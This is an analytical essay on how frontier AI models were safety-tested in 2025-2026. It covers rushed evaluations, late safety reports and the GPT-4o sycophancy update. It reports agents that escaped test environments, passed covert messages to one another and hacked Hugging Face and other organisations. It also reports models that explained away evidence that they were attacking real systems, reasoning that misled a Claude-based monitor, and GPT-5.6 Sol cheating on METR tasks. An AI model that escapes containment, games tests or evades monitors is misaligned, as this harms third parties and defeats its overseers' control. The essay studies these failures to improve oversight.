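Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, free for anyone to use, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the current state of the art. Google advertised the model as its most capable yet. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google explained that it considered the release "experimental". A short report appeared 22 days after the launch, and a fuller one on 28 April. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, describes a letter in which 60 UK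 lawmakers accused Google of also breaking commitments it signed at an international summit in 2024.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). When OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some of its safety scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), which was worse than o3's score. In July xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

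| Release | Rule in force | What the company did | Did it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's 2023 framework: test the model and release it only at "medium" risk or below | Ran the tests in a week | No, but it may have met the rule in form only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | White House pledge: publish a report on any major release beyond the state of the art | Published a report 22 days after launch | Probably |
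| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same pledge | Published no report at launch | Probably not, if other models were stronger |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI's 2025 framework: run automated tests before release | Gave testers days | No |

None of these rules set a minimum testing time, and the White House pledge had no deadline, so Google could argue that its late report still kept the pledge. That argument is weak because people who used the model in those 22 days had no report to read. Google may still have tested Gemini thoroughly and been slow to write up the results.

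One company called its release "experimental" and the other called its own "not a frontier model," and each label placed the release outside a rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for OpenAI. A release can violate a rule only if the rule applies, so a developer that decides when its rules apply can avoid most violations without testing for longer.

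### Testing time in 2026

The complaints continued as models became more capable. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks, as before. Many had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and each tester's usage was capped, so they reached the limit before they could finish a large test. Bigger tests also need more computing power, which is making some of them too expensive to build.

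Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving testers access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who demands another month may not get access to the next model.

Access has improved in other ways. For GPT-4.5, METR had an early version of the model a week before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had the final version, a second version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Better access makes each day of testing more useful, but testers still need enough days to run tests that require many attempts.

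The clearest case of a developer taking more time came in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen and attack its test environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August. The extra time went into safeguards during training rather than longer testing before release, and OpenAI took it only after a serious incident. Still, the pause showed that OpenAI's leaders can slow down when they want to.

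### The case for shorter testing

OpenAI defends its shorter safety testing mainly by pointing to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Computers can run in hours tests that once took people weeks, and OpenAI now releases improved models so often that a long manual test of each would be impractical. This argument is convincing for a small update to a well-understood model.

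The case for relying on automated tests alone is less convincing for a model that may have gained new abilities. These tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI's own framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Deeper tests exist to check the automated ones, but the advisory group may skip them if the automated scores are low. In terms of Reason's Swiss cheese model, a hole in one layer of defense can therefore create a hole in the next, because an automated test that misses an ability can lead the group to skip the deeper test that would have found it.

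Another defence is that testing can start before the model is finished. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, according to its account of external testing, and it told the Financial Times that the versions it tests are nearly identical to the ones it releases. A former technical employee called the practice bad. Starting early is a good way to gain time, so long as someone checks that the results still hold for the final model. Testers could repeat a sample of the tests on that model and rerun the whole set if the scores had changed. Without that check, the company makes the same assumption as the invented head of testing who approved a new model based on the old one's results.

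Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. If he is right, a longer wait before launch would protect against misuse by customers but not against harm by the model itself, and testers would need access throughout training. OpenAI had already promised tests before, during and after training in its 2023 framework, so his argument supports spreading testing out more than reducing it.

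Companies also argue that real use reveals problems no laboratory can. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi saying in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". The centre criticises this approach as testing on the public. Learning from real use works reasonably well for frequent, minor faults such as wrong answers, which a company can find and fix. But OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or beyond repair, and a company cannot learn from such harm in time to prevent it.

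Holding back part of a product is a better form of staged release. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice feature for further safety tests. The delay gave testers more time with the riskier part and let the company launch the rest on schedule.

### More time or penalties

Penalties would not have lengthened the GPT-4o tests, because OpenAI broke no rule about how long they had to last. Punishing the testers would not have helped either, because they did not choose the release date. It would also have done harm, because the people who told the Post about the shortened testing already feared retaliation.

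The case supports giving testers more time, and the simplest way to do that is to set the launch date only once the model is ready. Suppose a company plans to finish training on 4 May, test for four weeks and launch on 1 June. If training runs three weeks late and the launch date holds, the testers lose three of their four weeks. If the company instead commits to launching no sooner than four weeks after testers receive the final model, the launch moves to 22 June and the testers keep all four weeks. Outside testers would need the same guarantee, along with enough computing power to use the time.

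Some releases need less than four weeks of testing. The 2023 framework called for new tests whenever the computing power behind a model had more than doubled, and the same threshold could trigger the full four weeks. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that models can now gain abilities without much extra training, so a sharp rise in automated test scores should also trigger the full period. Someone outside the company should settle disputed cases, because otherwise calling a release "not a frontier model" will become the usual way to avoid the minimum.

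A company could adopt all these measures and abandon them the next time a rival was about to launch. OpenAI's promise of more testing time after GPT-4o apparently lasted less than a year. If a law or binding agreement set a minimum testing time and required a safety report on the day of release, a regulator could check both against dated records and fine a company that didn't comply. The company whose leaders set the launch date would pay the fine, and testers could cite the rule when someone asked them to finish in a week.

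## How AI models are evaluated in practice

A minimum testing period gives evaluators time, but they still have to decide how to use it. Nobody can run every test on every version of a model, so evaluators take samples, reuse old results and rely on judgement. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks all skilled work depends on shortcuts like these, and that they explain both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly.

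### Hollnagel's trade-off

When people take a shortcut, they are making what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People have limited time and effort to divide between preparing for a task and doing it. They prepare more when safety is the main concern than when output is. They cannot maximise both preparation and execution, and the task fails without some of each.

In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel argues that failures and successes have the same origins, though accident investigators often assume otherwise. Because resources are limited, people constantly adjust how they work, and their adjustments are always approximate. Hollnagel (2017) argues that these adjustments make work safe and effective but are also the reason it sometimes goes wrong.

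This is why work-as-done differs from work-as-imagined. Managers and designers have to imagine the work to plan it and to train people, so the gap is normal. It becomes dangerous mainly when they do not know about it.

The goals of European air traffic policy, for example, include safety, environmental benefits, capacity and low cost, as Hollnagel noted in a 2013 talk. If a storm closes part of the sky at a busy hour, a controller who leaves extra space between arriving aircraft delays flights and makes them burn more fuel. If she keeps them as close as the rules allow, she has less margin if a pilot replies late. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, guidance for aviation staff, warns that no compromise may satisfy every goal, and that after a bad outcome it is too easy to look at only one of them. The tight spacing usually gets everyone down on time, but after a near miss an investigator may call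 it careless.

Because any decision can be called a trade-off, a company can use the term to excuse any shortcut. The idea is more useful as a reason to ask what people gave up by taking a shortcut and how they would have found out if they were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong, and Willison (2025) compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

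OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

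Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared ratings and usage, and those users seemed to like it. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, as they do with each new model, in what staff call "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for a while, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet included their work in the launch process.

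OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

In Reason's terms this was a mistake. OpenAI's staff carried out the checks they had planned, considered the testers' unease and misjudged it. They did not override a rule, because the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the expert testers had no veto. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy. But by OpenAI's account nobody had recognised the behaviour as sycophancy, so nobody knowingly broke that rule. The case for calling it a violation would be much stronger if a tester had written that the model flattered people, contrary to the Model Spec, and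 managers had launched it anyway.

This conclusion relies on OpenAI's own account, and a company would rather admit a mistake than a violation. But the account is more believable because it includes the testers' unease, which makes OpenAI look worse.

This was a rule-based mistake. OpenAI followed the sensible rule that users' preferences show whether an update is good, but the rule did not hold here because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also relied on users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in the A/B test. The expert testers' reaction did not depend on users' approval, but OpenAI gave it less weight. Like the engineers who objected to launching *Challenger*, the testers had no numbers to support their concern.

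OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let some users try models early and give direct feedback. These remedies suit a mistake, since they improve both the information behind a launch decision and the rule for using it. But a company that stopped for every hunch would launch very little, so it also needs to know how reliable its testers' hunches are. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind since May 2024. Testers' unease about this one would be much stronger evidence of a problem if they hadn't felt the same about the others. OpenAI could find out how reliable their hunches are by recording each tester's reaction before each launch.

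### Test environments with an open connection

Anthropic regularly tests whether its models can break into computer networks, using invented companies as targets. The startup Irregular built some of these tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet, and in a few runs models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations.

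In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither had known about the connection, and neither company's account explains who misunderstood whom. Anthropic discovered the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

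In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the earlier search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It also agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate independently.

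The instructions to the models described work-as-imagined, meaning how the environment was supposed to be, and nobody had checked that it was set up that way. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is set up wrongly.

Leaving the connection open was an error, since there is no sign that anyone knew about it. Two latent conditions allowed it to do harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had also generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records after the fact. Sampling works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. If reviewers had read a random tenth of the 141,006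 runs, they would have had about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing at least one of the six.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that a typical job involves running thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Its staff usually check that an invented company's name does not belong to a real one, but in one test they missed a match. Irregular added that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software struggles because a simulated attack is supposed to look suspicious. These are good reasons why people reading the records might miss an incident, but they do not explain why nobody checked the connection before the runs began, which would not have required reading any records.

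Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized Irregular in The Record's article *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* for giving three different explanations for the matching name: an oversight by its staff, the obscurity of the real site, and the possibility that new sites appear after a test is written. Only continual rechecking would help with new sites, and it would not help if the name had matched from the start. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward said.

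Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations during tests by the same supplier, Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Hiring an outside evaluator should add an independent layer of defence, but when several developers hire the same one, a single fault can affect them all. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations after the summer's incidents and found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

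Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Evaluators must confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, state which targets are allowed and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic also built software that stops a run when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access.

### A second look at the models

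In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It withdrew that interpretation in September because it now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been too willing to do harm to finish the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

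Anthropic was less thorough so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. That was reasonable, because it labelled the July account as its current understanding, kept investigating and published the correction. The early conclusion was also more comfortable for the company, since a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model's behaviour.

The September report also described an earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. One version was trained with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic was unsure about the quality of these exercises and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so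 Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

As with GPT-4o, the company had a faint warning of a problem, but the people who had tried the model had a clear preference, and the company followed it. Both companies treated weak evidence of a problem as evidence that the problem was small, though neither decision was a violation.

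### When the tests run out

Judgement matters more when a model scores too high for any of the tests to show that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic had set thresholds on simpler tasks, reasoning that a model below them could not do the whole job. That month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had roughly reached those thresholds.

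Because Opus 4.6 passed these tests, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model could replace a researcher. The company relied instead on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it already could with powerful enough ones. In one automated test, an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's score.

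The survey covered only 16 employees. Even if they were a random sample of staff, their unanimity would be compatible with about 17 per cent of all staff disagreeing. The main problem, which a bigger survey would not solve, is that they were estimating what the model could do with tools that nobody had yet built. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic recognised the difficulty and had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than the previous one, so that it would not have to rely on such judgements.

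METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. NASA similarly relied on earlier successful launches. METR wrote its review in March, two months after an early version of the same model had reached outside systems during a test, which nobody discovered until August. METR's statement was still true because it was about public use, but METR could count only incidents that someone had noticed.

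Harder tests would reduce the need for judgement, but they cost money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber test, built on serious unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but the test would not be contained, and other testers had just learned that theirs weren't either.

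### Models that test models

Another way to save time is to have a model do some of the testing. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but did not think this had been a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals.

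That reasoning is somewhat circular, because if the model helped repair the tests that look for dangerous goals, the lack of evidence for such goals depends partly on the model's own work. The practice is probably harmless when the model fixes a crash and an engineer reads the change, but it is riskier when busy teams accept code they do not fully understand, as Anthropic warned might happen. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight", though he praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail.

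Anthropic later found direct evidence that one model can mislead another. It gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a system that uses a Claude model to monitor for dangerous behaviour. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving the actions, their results and the instructions, the monitor flagged about half. It did catch another model's incident with the reasoning left in, so a developer should test such a system both with and without the reasoning.

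Anthropic criticized safety tests more broadly in a paper of 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, it argued that many tests use a single question and measure how often the model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, although a person in distress may need sympathy and help finding support. A model might also refuse a harmful request at first but give in after several follow-up questions. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

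Long conversations produce more text than people can read, so this method also needs models as judges. Anthropic warned in its paper that these judges can miss harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. They may rate an answer safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. In August, Anthropic had introduced a benchmark that measures how well models judge proposals for safety research. The model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Judging proposals is a different task from judging whether an answer is harmful, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agreed with each other.

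The same problem affects research on fixing misalignment. When Claude devised the fixes in one experiment, Anthropic rejected a fix only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen beforehand. Anthropic acknowledged that the fixes it accepted might have damaged abilities it had not measured.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when tests run as planned, evaluators sometimes still have to decide what the results mean. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected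 answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the result in two other ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator drops the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60 per cent, but it rests on half the data. When METR dropped such attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

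None of the three ways of scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task honestly, or cheating may have been easier. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement. It used other scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the general trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This was also a judgement call, and it relied partly on the developer's own figures. But METR published all three results and its reason for distrusting them, so readers could see how much the results depended on how cheating was scored.

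METR also found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch and report this, the monitoring would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. That inference is plausible but limited, because catching open misbehaviour is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a model that hides it. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. It thought a test before release could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

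### Telling a sensible shortcut from a dangerous one

Hollnagel argues that good and bad outcomes come from the same adjustments, so an outcome alone cannot show whether a shortcut was sensible. A better guide is how quickly people would notice a failure and whether they could undo it. OpenAI was wrong to rely on user trials, but users exposed the mistake within days and the company could restore the old model. Anthropic relied on an unchecked environment without such feedback, and outsiders were harmed before anyone looked. A shortcut that is acceptable for a change in a chatbot's tone may therefore be unacceptable in a test of hacking, even if it saves the same amount of time.

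It also matters whether the people who approve the release know about the shortcut. METR's readers could allow for its uncertain scores, and Anthropic's leaders could allow for a survey of 16 people, but nobody could allow for an open network connection that everyone believed was closed. A written list of what testers skipped or assumed would not expose every false belief, but someone could check it, starting with the assumption that the network was sealed.

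The most direct check is to do the work thoroughly on a random sample and compare the results. Engineers could take a few tests a model had repaired, rebuild them without its help, and see whether the scores changed. Employees who say a model cannot do a job could write down their predictions before a longer trial. A company could also plant faults in its test environments. If it planted 20 and its reviewers found 12, they would probably be missing about 40 per cent of the real ones, assuming the planted faults were equally hard to spot. Anthropic has reason to try this because its reviewers dismissed some valid warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms.

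These comparisons should include releases that went well, because the shortcuts behind them otherwise go unnoticed. They should also record the direction of each error. Honest approximations ought to err in both directions, sometimes delaying a safe model and sometimes letting an unsafe one through. If a company's shortcuts nearly always make its models look safer than the thorough check does, the company should suspect that the launch date is influencing its testers' judgement, even if they are all sincere.

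## Warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

For months, nobody at Anthropic noticed the open network connection in its tests. OpenAI had a similar failure the same summer, but some of its staff had noticed warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) left an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Two weeks before the breach, a security alert had led other staff to the same agents.

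### Turner's stages of a disaster

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents and disasters in Britain and published his conclusions in a 1976 article and a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. He wanted to know why organizations with capable staff and safety rules failed to foresee disasters that looked obvious afterwards. He found that somebody usually had the relevant information but misread it or had no reason to pass it on.

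One of his cases was a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, where a train hit a very slow road transporter in 1968 and killed 11 people. The barriers came down only seconds before a train arrived, too late for such a vehicle to get clear. The railway had arranged for drivers of slow loads to telephone the signalman before crossing, but the transporter's crew and its police escort did not know this.

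Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages.

| Turner's stage | What happens | The OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting point | People share beliefs about the hazards and take precautions to match | Staff regard the test environments as sealed |
| Incubation | Events that contradict those beliefs build up, but people miss or misread them | May to early July |
| Precipitating event | Something forces everyone to notice the danger | The alert of 19 July and the discovery next day |
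| Onset | The harm occurs | The breach of 11 to 13 July |
| Rescue and salvage | People contain the damage | The shutdowns from 20 July |
| Cultural readjustment | An inquiry leads people to change their beliefs and precautions | The reports and new rules from August |

Turner described several ways warnings fail during incubation. Shared assumptions make the evidence look harmless. Different groups hold different pieces of it, and insiders discount complaints from outsiders. People may also deal with a well-defined problem, which he called a decoy, and so overlook a vaguer and more dangerous one.

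In Turner's account, people may never combine the evidence, whereas in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, engineers studied the damaged seals together for years and came to accept them.

### Late May to 7 July

During training in May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents impossible tasks, which required files from the internet while the agents' access to it was blocked. Agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software to the tests, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

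OpenAI did not identify the team or anyone the team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May". But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage of the problem in July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Both accounts can be true, because a team can know something that the people with the authority to act on it do not.

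The team may have been able to stop the run it was watching. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so staff were probably unsure of these things in May. The company also says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Researchers who see an agent cheat in training may well treat it as a training flaw to fix later and not think to call the security team.

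The delay did more harm than it would have in most of Turner's cases, because the agents were still learning, whereas NASA's seals did not become more likely to leak between flights. The model behind most of the July activity trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication and complex cheating had both become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The model's training had sometimes rewarded the cheating.

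On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and found that agents were using messages to help them move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Responders investigated this warning and judged the activity tolerable, so it was not missed.

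OpenAI has not explained the judgement. One likely reason for it is that a simulated attack is supposed to look suspicious, as Irregular said of its own tests. People can also feel they have shown an alarm to be false when they have only found its source.

Responders identified the messages on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about them.

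Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the shared service fail. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, closed the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's maker, and on 7 July it resumed the hacking tests. On 8 July, agents left the test environment again by another route.

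The repair looks like one of Turner's decoys. The responders competently fixed a clear problem, a software flaw. The vaguer problem was that agents were cooperating to get out, and they still had a reason to look for another flaw. Rebuilding the service also wiped the messages from it. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage, so someone could have read them before the tests resumed, but apparently nobody who understood them did.

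Of the three occasions, the restart was probably the easiest time to act. On 27 June, OpenAI would have had to interrupt work because of an ambiguous alert. By 7 July the tests had already stopped, and somebody had to decide to restart them. OpenAI could have required that person to explain why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how.

### The breach and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

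Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's shared service among its evidence. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had the address on 17 July, but it was unlikely to come up in a conversation about customer data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, this time about unusual activity involving its own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), who reconstructed the timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI stopped the tests and made its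 role public on 21 July.

In Turner's order, the precipitating event comes before the harm. But OpenAI learned of the harm a week after the worst of it had ended, because someone else had suffered it. The two warnings that made OpenAI act, on 5 and 19 July, both involved a compromise of its own systems. Earlier, in late May and on 27 June, agents had exceeded their limits but had not yet broken anything OpenAI needed.

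Hindsight makes these four dates stand out, a weakness Turner's method shares with Reason's. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its on-call staff considered that month. The decision of 27 June looks much more reasonable if they dismissed two hundred alerts and were wrong about only one than if they dismissed five. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in many cases, though, because staff investigated the warnings at the time.

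### Errors, violations and latent conditions

The failures on OpenAI's side fall mostly into two of Reason's categories.

| Failure | Category | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The team's observation in May did not reach the leaders of the July response | Latent condition: unclear rules on what to report | A written list of behaviour that staff must report |
| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | Mistake | A rule to stop first when agents leave their limits |
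| The tests resumed on 7 July after repairs to the service | Mistake | Separate approval for a restart |
| No software read the agents' reasoning during these tests | Latent condition | Monitoring of every test that gives agents tools |
| Agents faced tasks that no model had ever solved | Latent condition | An accepted way for an agent to give up |

OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents may have discussed these tasks more partly because they spent longer on them and had more time to write. OpenAI still considers the unsolved tasks a substantial contributor to the incident, because the agents rarely gave up and some turned to riskier methods.

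The missing monitors and reduced safeguards began as defensible choices. To find out the most a model can do, a company has to switch off the filters that block hacking. But it then needs stronger protection around the test, and OpenAI relied on the test environment for that.

Nothing on the public record shows that any member of staff knowingly broke a rule, but that record is thin. Whether the agents committed violations is a separate question, since the category assumes a person who understands the rule. In its August report, OpenAI focused on technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

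The breach happened that week, but the decisions in late May, on 27 June and about the repair were made at other times. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They had no comparable records of why people let the tests continue. If somebody objected on 27 June and a manager overruled them because of a deadline, that might not appear in either August report.

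### How one condition weakens every defence

Several of Reason's cheese slices make a strong defence only if their holes are independent.

Suppose every release passes through a test, a review and a monitoring system, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the chance of a dangerous model getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the company rushes one release in ten. When rushed, each layer misses 55 per cent of dangerous models, because the testers, reviewers and engineers are all short of time. Otherwise each misses 5 per cent. Each layer still misses 10 per cent on average (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5).

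| | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary releases, nine in ten | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Rushed releases, one in ten | 55% | 16.6% |
| All releases together | 10% | 1.7% |

About 17 times as many dangerous models get through as the simple multiplication predicts, and more than 99 per cent of them do so during a rush. A manager who checked each layer's record separately would see the reassuring 10 per cent three times and no sign of the problem.

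Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would cut the failures only from 1.7 to 0.9 per cent, because the same rush would weaken it too. If the layers were independent, it would cut them tenfold. Making one of the existing three layers unaffected by the rush would help more. If the monitoring system missed a steady 10 per cent whatever the schedule, the total would fall to about 0.3 per cent, although that layer would be no better on average than before. A company could achieve this by giving one check to people whose deadlines do not depend on the launch. Postponing rushed releases until all three layers worked normally would reduce the total to 0.0125 per cent.

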